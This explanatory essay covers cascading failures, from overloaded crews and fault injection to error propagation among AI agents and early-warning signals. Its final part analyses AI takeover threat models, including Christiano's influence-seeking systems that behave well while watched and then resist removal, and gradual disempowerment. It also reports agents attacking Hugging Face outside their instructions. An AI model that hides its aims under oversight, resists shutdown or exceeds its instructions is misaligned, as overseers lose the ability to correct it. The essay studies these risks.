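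Reducing the load also helps. In one case that Rudolph and Repenning discuss, an aircraft carrier had several planes with mechanical trouble waiting to land and sent one to an airfield ashore. That plane ran out of fuel and its crew ejected. The loss cost the navy at least $38 million, but the other planes landed safely. The diversion may have prevented something worse, though nobody can know.

This advice applies to problems that people already know how to solve. If the problem is new, following the usual procedure faster may not help. Many emergencies combine new problems with many familiar ones.

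The model's curve comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which psychologists first derived from mice that received electric shocks in a maze. Critics doubt that the law applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning answer that the evidence is better for urgent tasks, and their tipping point requires only a backlog that persists and performance that eventually falls, not the rising half of the curve. Performance must fall below the rate at which interruptions arrive. If an exhausted crew could still resolve six interruptions a minute and only five arrived, it would always catch up. The model therefore explains well how such a collapse could happen, but nobody can use it to find a particular crew's limit without measuring how that crew performs under pressure.

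### Simulating individuals

The equations above treat a crew as a single unit. An agent-based simulation gives each person, firm or machine its own rules and lets them interact, so it is the better choice when differences between individuals affect the result. An "agent" here is any simulated individual, with or without AI.

An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978 also applies to a bank run. Suppose one of 100 depositors withdraws her money whatever happens, the second does so once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 will withdraw. If the second depositor waits for two others instead, only the first person withdraws, although the average threshold (the number of withdrawals a depositor waits for) has risen from 49.50 to just 49.51. An equation based on the average would predict nearly the same outcome in both cases.

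Aggregate equations are still better when individuals are alike and mix freely, or when data exist only for totals. They need fewer assumptions, run faster and make it easier to see why something happened.

In 2002 Robert Axtell and colleagues published an agent-based simulation of Long House Valley in Arizona, where a farming population grew for centuries and then left around 1300. Each simulated household grew maize, moved when it expected a poor harvest, and could split or die out. The researchers estimated each year's harvest from tree rings and other evidence. The simulated population rose and fell much as the real one had, but some households stayed after 1300, which the researchers took as a sign that drought alone did not explain why everyone left.

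Marco Janssen rebuilt the model in 2009 and found that its close match with history depended mainly on two numbers that set how much food the land could provide. Assuming that the valley always held as many people as it could feed worked nearly as well. The match was weak evidence for the household rules, because very different rules could produce the same history. Modellers can reduce this problem by checking several patterns at once, such as where people lived and how many there were, and by testing the model on data they did not use to adjust it.

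The problem is worse for events that have never happened. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) recommends simulation and scenario mapping for AI risks that arise from competition, loss of trust and other social feedback. These methods can expose an assumption or suggest what to monitor, but there is no history to check the results against. People may also mistake an imagined scenario for an actual result. Kilian gives the example of 2023 news reports that an AI-controlled drone had attacked its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The Air Force then explained that this had been only a thought experiment.

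### Breaking things on purpose

A simulation includes only the connections its makers know about. Engineers can find others through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in a real system and seeing what else stops working. They may discover that a backup needs a password that has expired, or that an alarm goes to someone who has left the company.

Netflix made deliberate testing famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of a whole AWS region. It said these rehearsals helped it get through the AWS outage of September 2015 with only a brief disruption, although one press report listed it among the sites that had trouble for hours.

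A stress test applies a heavier load than usual. If a service might suffer a metastable failure, engineers should also return the load to normal and check that the service recovers, which is the most important result of the test.

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first and waits before extending it. A staged release would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed machines at once. Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first stage. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, releasing the change to 1,000 machines has only a 10% chance of revealing it, while 30,000 machines give a 95% chance. The length of the wait matters too, because some defects, like the one behind Microsoft's outage, stay hidden for months.

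Microsoft's outage also needed three ordinary conditions at once, and there are too many such combinations to test them all. A system with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 groups of three. At one test a day, the pairs would take more than three years and the groups of three nearly 54. Engineers have to choose which combinations to test, so hazard analysis is still useful for finding the most likely or most harmful ones.

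Social responses are even harder to test. Bank regulators use stress tests to estimate how much banks would lose in an imagined crisis. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates, whereas Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates rose. The bank was not yet subject to that test, but passing it would have shown little about the danger from rising rates. Just before the bank failed, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. A regulator can assume a run like this in a calculation but can't stage one to see how people behave.

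Tests can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a safety test of the reactor's emergency power supply, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation of OpenAI's agents. Before injecting a fault, engineers should limit how far it can spread, make sure they can reverse the fault and decide what result will end the test.

### Predicting how an error will spread among AI agents

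Testing every possible error in every team of AI agents would take a great many runs. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of errors from measurements of individual agents. Their method, REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one with a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs, with separate scores for factual errors, unsupported statements, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

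REPA estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, then combines these estimates along the routes that messages take. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's output by 0.8, and the second agent passes on half of any change it receives. The second agent's output then changes by 0.4. If a third agent reads both outputs and passes on half of each change, the final answer changes by

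0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The real calculation does this for all four kinds of error at once.

The main study used three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate and a vote, on questions that required several documents to answer. It measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the test conditions in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly from the original change.

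REPA predicted the size of the change in the answer barely better than the regression did, with average errors of about 0.23 and 0.25 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation averaged 0.81 across ten sets of questions but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well (0.82) but was off by an average of 0.39. An operator could use REPA to decide which of two arrangements is more sensitive to errors, but not to reliably predict how much an error will change the answer.

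The regression was also a weak baseline because it used one formula for each arrangement, regardless of where the error started, while REPA was given the starting point. That information alone may explain some of REPA's advantage. The scores also have limits. The language model that assigned them for these predictions was given details of the planted error, though it was told not to treat those details as evidence. A large change in wording or content also does not necessarily make the final answer wrong.

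In the experiments, when every agent that read the shared task received the same factual error, the teams' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In these tests, a common cause did far more harm than an error that had to spread from one agent to the others.

Yu and colleagues got promising results when they used a related calculation to choose repairs. They disabled some agents and used each method to pick one to restore. Restoring REPA's picks raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team.

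These results probably carry over to fixed routines, such as a team that always researches, drafts and checks a report in the same order. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended work, in which agents choose their own tools, change their plans and decide whom to ask. REPA requires a known message route, but in such work the error itself may change the route. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent, which may need repeating after each model update. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with models from other companies or with teams that mix models.

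### Can a system warn that it is close to a tipping point?

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, climates, markets and other complex systems may give similar warnings before a sudden change. One is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers slowly from small disturbances, as it also does when a loop gain is close to 1.

The crew in the worked example would behave this way. A small excess in its backlog halves in about 30 seconds at 5.1 arrivals a minute, but takes three and a half minutes to halve at 9.9. At the higher rate, disturbances last long enough to overlap. If random disturbances stay the same size, this overlap increases the variance of the backlog about sevenfold and raises the correlation between one minute's backlog and the next from 0.25 to 0.82. An observer could detect these changes without knowing the equations.

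*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment on a whole lake. Researchers added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food web and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the signals can occur outside computer simulations, but the researchers caused the change themselves and knew which lake to watch.

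A warning signal that appears in models can be of little use in real monitoring. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, would rely on a signal only if theory predicts it, the available data can reveal it, and it helps to predict a collapse. The signal met the first condition for honeybee colonies, since mathematical models of them recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse. Detecting this reliably took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives the signals were detectable but did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was slightly more useful, though still not very accurate.

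False alarms are a particular problem when collapses are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 services are approaching a tipping point, and a warning signal appears in 80% of those services and 10% of the others. It will produce 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

Some warnings that look like false alarms are followed by a different kind of change. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for early warning signals in students' scores on mathematics exercises. Of the students whose signals appeared early, nearly 78% later had a major change in their scores. The signals can't show whether a change will be for better or worse, so a teacher would still have to find out what was happening.

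A system can also approach a tipping point without a visible warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that stable behaviour in one part of a system can hide slowing recovery until very late if observers measure the wrong quantity. A shop that records only its average response time might overlook an internal queue that is recovering more and more slowly. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) recommends combining several measures, because slower recovery and a shrinking distance to the tipping point are different things.

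No such measure can warn of a sudden shock to a system far from its tipping point. In the worked example, a crew with only 5.1 arrivals a minute recovers quickly from small disturbances, but a burst of 15 would overwhelm it. CrowdStrike's file likewise crashed machines that had been working normally.

Rudolph and Repenning suggest that overloaded teams get a more specific warning when the backlog keeps growing but the number of problems resolved per minute starts to fall. In the worked example with 7.5 arrivals per minute, the fall begins at a backlog of 10, well before the tipping point of 15. With 9.9 arrivals per minute, the tipping point is 11, which leaves almost no time to react. Software engineers could also measure recovery directly by briefly removing one server each week and timing how long the service takes to settle. They would not have to wait for natural disturbances, but they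 would need records of real outages to find out whether slower recovery predicts them.

### Choosing a method

The online shop could use each method for a different question.

| Question | Method | What it needs | Rough time for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a backlog keep growing by itself? | System dynamics | Estimates of rates and delays | Days |
| Would customers react differently enough to change the result? | Agent-based simulation | Data on individuals and their connections | Months |
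| Does the backup server really take over? | Fault injection | A system that engineers can restore quickly | Hours or days |
| How much traffic can the shop handle, and does it recover afterwards? | Stress test | Realistic traffic and a safe place to run it | Days |
| Does a new version have an unexpected defect? | Staged release | Separate groups of users and a way to undo the change | Hours to weeks |
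| Which arrangement of AI agents spreads errors least? | Measurements of each agent | A fixed routine and about 100 measurements per agent | Days |
| Is the shop losing its ability to recover? | Early-warning signals | Long, frequent records | Months or years |

If a launch is a week away, the shop has no time to build an agent-based simulation, but it can test its backup and release the new version in stages. A simulation is more useful before the shop commits to a design, when changes are still easy to make.

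The harm a failed test could cause also limits which tests an organisation can run. A streaming company can switch off a server while people are watching, since the worst likely result is an interrupted film, but a hospital can't do the same with its prescription system. The hospital could instead practise on a copy with invented patients. It would learn more by not telling staff the exact time, because people who expect a drill may already have the paper forms ready.

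## Could a cascade of automation failures become impossible to recover from?

A hospital whose computers fail can switch to paper forms, but it still needs electricity, telephones and deliveries. If automated systems ran all of these and failed together, the forms would help little. Some researchers worry that such a failure could spread so far that people would never regain control. This has never happened, so the argument that it could rests on imagined scenarios, evidence from smaller failures and reasoning about what could prevent a recovery.

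### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described such a cascade in *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those they met in training, and they start to fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which causes more systems to fail in the same way. Frightened people make matters worse as the incentives that normally keep institutions working break down.

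For example, a flood might close a large port. Software that orders food for shops has never handled such a shortage, so it orders ten times what the shops need. Delivery firms' software then sends lorries to the wrong towns, which creates shortages where there were none.

An unrecoverable cascade would require four conditions. Essential services must depend on automation. Many automated systems must fail in the same period, either because they share a weakness or because each failure changes the circumstances in which the others operate. People must have lost the ability to do the work themselves. And the failures must spread faster than anyone can disconnect the systems. Researchers have some evidence relevant to these conditions, since different AI models often make the same mistakes and people can lose skills they seldom use. Nobody has shown that all four conditions hold for any country's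 essential services.

Christiano also assumes that some of the AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Such a system might behave as intended as long as cooperating was to its advantage. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure, it might gain more by securing its position in the aftermath. Christiano thinks such a disaster would differ from an ordinary accident mainly because it would leave behind powerful systems that people probably couldn't remove.

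This assumption is much of the reason the disaster would be permanent. If the failed systems were merely broken, people could switch them off and rebuild, however slowly. In a later interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to undo a very large transfer of work to AI. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them. Ordinary dependence on AI could leave people without alternatives, but the systems would have to resist people to stop them from trying to take the work back.

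Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people may come to understand their world less well. Today, whoever installs an AI system often has to understand both the system and the job it will do, but AI could take over that work too. After a failure, few people might know how the parts had worked together.

A reader of the 2019 post objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore try to prevent one. The reader compared the scenario to every national leader launching a coup on the same day, which is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Another reader replied that close coordination may be unnecessary, because many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period after central authority collapsed. Neither comparison shows how AI systems would behave, but the objection identifies a gap in Christiano's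 scenario, which needs a reason for many systems to turn against people at about the same time.

In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would get AI systems to try to do what their users want, at least well enough to avoid catastrophe. But he warned that if people succeed in stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them. The simulated power grid that had more large blackouts after its operators prevented small ones is a partial precedent.

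### Routes without a sudden collapse

Other researchers reach a permanent loss by different mechanisms, and some need no cascade at all.

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes that persist no matter which agents carry them out. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because those that don't will lose to competitors. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up resources that people need to live. This can happen without any single AI system seeking power. If one company stopped, its competitors would take over its business, so removing a faulty system would not end the process. People would have to change the rules for all the companies at once.

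The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. In her accumulative scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption slowly weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse. That event may be ordinary, so an investigator who looked only at it would miss most of the cause.

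Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly warns that decisions to use AI may together leave people with little influence over their future, even if each decision is sensible and each system works as designed.

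In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) excludes the most dramatic scenarios by assuming that no person or organisation dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Under these assumptions, AI still contributes to several harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. Bales argues that these could do more damage together than separately, because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest.

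Bales gives four ways this could happen. Inequality may cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies may exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people may buy protection from the harms and so have less reason to act. Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. He then sees three speculative routes from there to a permanent loss: a small group could entrench its power, AI systems could end up making most important decisions, or AI systems could seize control from a society too weak to resist.

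Bales deliberately leaves out interactions that would reduce harm. He acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would be negative feedback. His argument therefore shows how harms could reinforce one another, but not that they would do so on balance. He claims only that the possibility is plausible enough to investigate.

Some writers call this kind of positive feedback a disempowerment spiral. A threat weakens people's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city may bribe the police and intimidate witnesses, which makes the gang harder to stop as it grows. A spiral can weaken people's ability to recognise the threat, act against it or work together. Recovery may become impossible long before people have lost everything.

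| Argument | What drives it | Is a sudden disaster necessary? | What would prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's cascade | Shocks that take automated systems outside their tested range | Yes | No human fallback, and AI systems that hold on to influence |
| Critch | Competition between automated companies | No | Competitors replace anyone who stops |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulated harms followed by a trigger | Yes, but it may be an ordinary one | Society has lost its resilience |
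| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people in institutions | No | Institutions no longer need people |
| Bales | Harms that weaken the response to other harms | No | Entrenched power, or AI systems in control |

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 relevant documents from 1,781 and concluded that large-scale AI risks tend to build up instead of arriving suddenly. They recorded what researchers wrote without judging whether it was plausible, so their review is evidence about researchers' concerns more than about the risks themselves.

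### From large to unrecoverable

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: humanity could become extinct, survivors could permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation, or people could live on, perhaps in comfort, without any realistic way to regain influence over their future. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to establish any of the three, because even an enormous disaster can be temporary.

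A long delay does not prove that recovery is impossible. A region that has had no electricity for a year may still get it back in the second. People live in many places, and some depend much less on complex infrastructure than others. Recovery also does not require restoring today's technology, as long as people regain the capacities they need.

A simple model shows how a region might pass a point beyond which it can't stop the damage by itself. Suppose that the share of services out of action would grow by 20% a week without repairs, as one breakdown leads to others. If nearly everything else is working, crews can repair 50% of the damage in a week. But the crews need fuel, telephones and spare parts, so their capacity falls in proportion to the services lost. If a share *d* of services is down, they repair

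50% × (1 − *d*)

of the damage each week. When 40% of services are down, they repair 30% of the damage, which is more than the 20% growth, so the region recovers. When 70% are down, they repair only 15%, and the damage keeps growing. The tipping point is at 60%.

If staff are out of practice and can repair only 25% of the damage a week even in good conditions, the tipping point falls to 20%. Outside help raises the tipping point, because the helpers' capacity doesn't depend on the region's own services.

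| Damage that outside crews repair each week | Tipping point with practised staff | Tipping point with staff out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of services down | 20% of services down |
| 10% | 80% | 60% |
| 25% | None | None |

A region recovers from any loss if it gets enough outside help. If the same failure hits every region at once, there is no outside help, and regions that had always recovered before may pass a tipping point nobody knew about.

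Even then, the model doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. The damage stops growing when nothing is left to fail, and survivors could start again with simpler tools. Showing that the loss would be permanent requires explaining why those attempts would keep failing. Christiano points to AI systems that resist removal, and Critch points to competition that punishes anyone who withdraws. Broken machines alone wouldn't prevent recovery unless the cascade killed nearly everyone or destroyed something that people can't replace.

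### The case for resilience

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premise that society will become dependent on AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and test new tools before trusting them. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Companies could also control AI systems with several layers of ordinary protection, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen society's general ability to absorb shocks, because nobody can predict which ones will come.

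Past infrastructure failures give this view some support. In 2007 nine generators with a combined output of 4,457 megawatts shut down across three US states, but local customers lost only 37 megawatts of supply, according to IEEE PES's *System Disturbance and Blackout Analysis* (2023). The rest of the grid made up the difference. In August 2003 a software bug in an Ohio control room helped turn a manageable local blackout into a regional cascade, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on* recounts. Power took a week to return to some remote areas.

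People also improvise when parts of a system fail. An expert on complex systems told WBUR (2019) that small problems happen in these systems all the time, and that big outages are uncommon because people usually deal with the small problems successfully. During the November ground stop, for example, controllers used the channels that still worked to land aircraft already in the air.

AI systems that still worked as intended could help people recover. Christiano thought it hard to see how "unaided humans" could withstand the cascade he described. In the comments on his post, Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would quickly use it to repair much of the damage from less trustworthy AI. This help would be most valuable if the more trustworthy systems didn't share the weakness behind the original failure.

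### What past recoveries leave out

Most of these recoveries relied on help from places the failure had not reached. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, electricity from France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid, and its transmission network was working again early the next morning. CrowdStrike's faulty file left most of the world's computers working, so staff could use them to organise repairs. A much wider failure could remove this help. Societies have recovered well from partial failures, but there is no modern example of everything failing at once.

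Recovery also takes coordination. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together. During the 2003 blackout, some radio stations went off the air when their backup generators failed, and officials had trouble broadcasting emergency instructions. The blackout had damaged a tool for responding to it, which was a small step towards a disempowerment spiral. The process went no further because enough other ways to communicate and restore power remained.

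Layered defences also protect less well when their failures are correlated, as Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). People may be unable to take over by hand, because manual equipment can disappear along with their skills. For example, training staff would not help a water plant that has removed its manual valves to save money. Slow adoption gives people time to notice such losses, but doesn't ensure that they will pay to prevent them.

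Adoption can be fast. At the software company He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests ten months after managers set their target. Software is unusually easy to automate, and hospitals or power stations may change much more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But power stations also use software, so fast change in one industry can reach others through the products they buy.

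These replies weaken the argument that society will recover because it always has, but they don't show that recovery would fail. On this evidence, the claim that a cascade could be long and very destructive is easier to defend than the claim that it could be permanent.

### Scenarios, estimates and observations

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts discuss scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They write that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. They also recommend strengthening society's ability to withstand shocks. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its assessment of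 current systems is already somewhat dated. The attack involved many agents acting together outside their instructions, but it was not an unrecoverable failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki wrote their analysis in October 2026 and give no probability of a permanent loss. They offer a way to organise one instead. If *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after it has happened, then

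chance of permanent loss = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without *C*).

The last term covers gradual routes such as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. An analyst who considers only sudden catastrophes implicitly sets this term to zero.

The formula also shows why *Q* can mislead by itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and that ten of these never recover, so *Q* is 90%. New safeguards then prevent 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones. Eight of the remaining 38 catastrophes are permanent, so *Q* falls to 79%, even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe has dropped from 1% to 0.8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

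Researchers sometimes publish personal estimates. In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any means, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He called these best guesses, not the output of a model. The 46% is conditional on people building such AI, and neither figure is an estimate of the probability of the cascade he described in 2019.

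Breaking the cascade into premises doesn't produce a reliable probability either. If each of its four premises and the assumption about influence had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be about 33% if they were independent, but 80% if they were always true or false together. They are unlikely to be independent, because a society that depends heavily on automation will probably also have fewer people who can do the work by hand.

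### What could be measured now

The whole scenario can't be tested, but companies and governments can measure quantities that bear on each part of it.

| Premise | What to measure | What would make the scenario less plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Share of critical functions that rely on one supplier, directly or through others | No supplier's failure stops more than a few functions |
| Correlated failure | How many different systems fail under the same unusual conditions | Most systems keep working when one fails |
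| Loss of human fallback | Time to restore a service by hand, compared with how long stored fuel, food or medicine will last | Staff restore the service well before supplies run out |
| Speed | Time from the first fault to the loss of the service, compared with the time operators need to disconnect it | Operators can act first |
| Systems that seek influence | How often AI agents resist shutdown or obtain access they don't need, in tests and in use | They rarely do so, even when they have the opportunity |

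Counting direct suppliers can miss a shared dependence. A country might have five payment companies that all rent servers from the same cloud provider, so it really depends on one company. Tests of influence-seeking are the hardest to interpret, because Christiano's argument implies that an influence-seeking system would behave well whenever it expected people to be watching. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of safety, although a bad one would be informative.

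Operators can reduce several of these risks without settling whether AI systems will ever seek influence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that organisations check whether an AI system will be used in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, and assess how failures could spread between it and connected systems. It also recommends limiting what the system can access and what it has permission to do.

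The time needed to restore a service by hand is probably the easiest quantity to measure, though the test costs money and causes some disruption. A water company could run one plant manually for a day each year and record how long staff take to reach normal output. In some years it should forbid them to call the software supplier or borrow engineers from neighbouring companies, because in a widespread failure those people would be busy with other plants.
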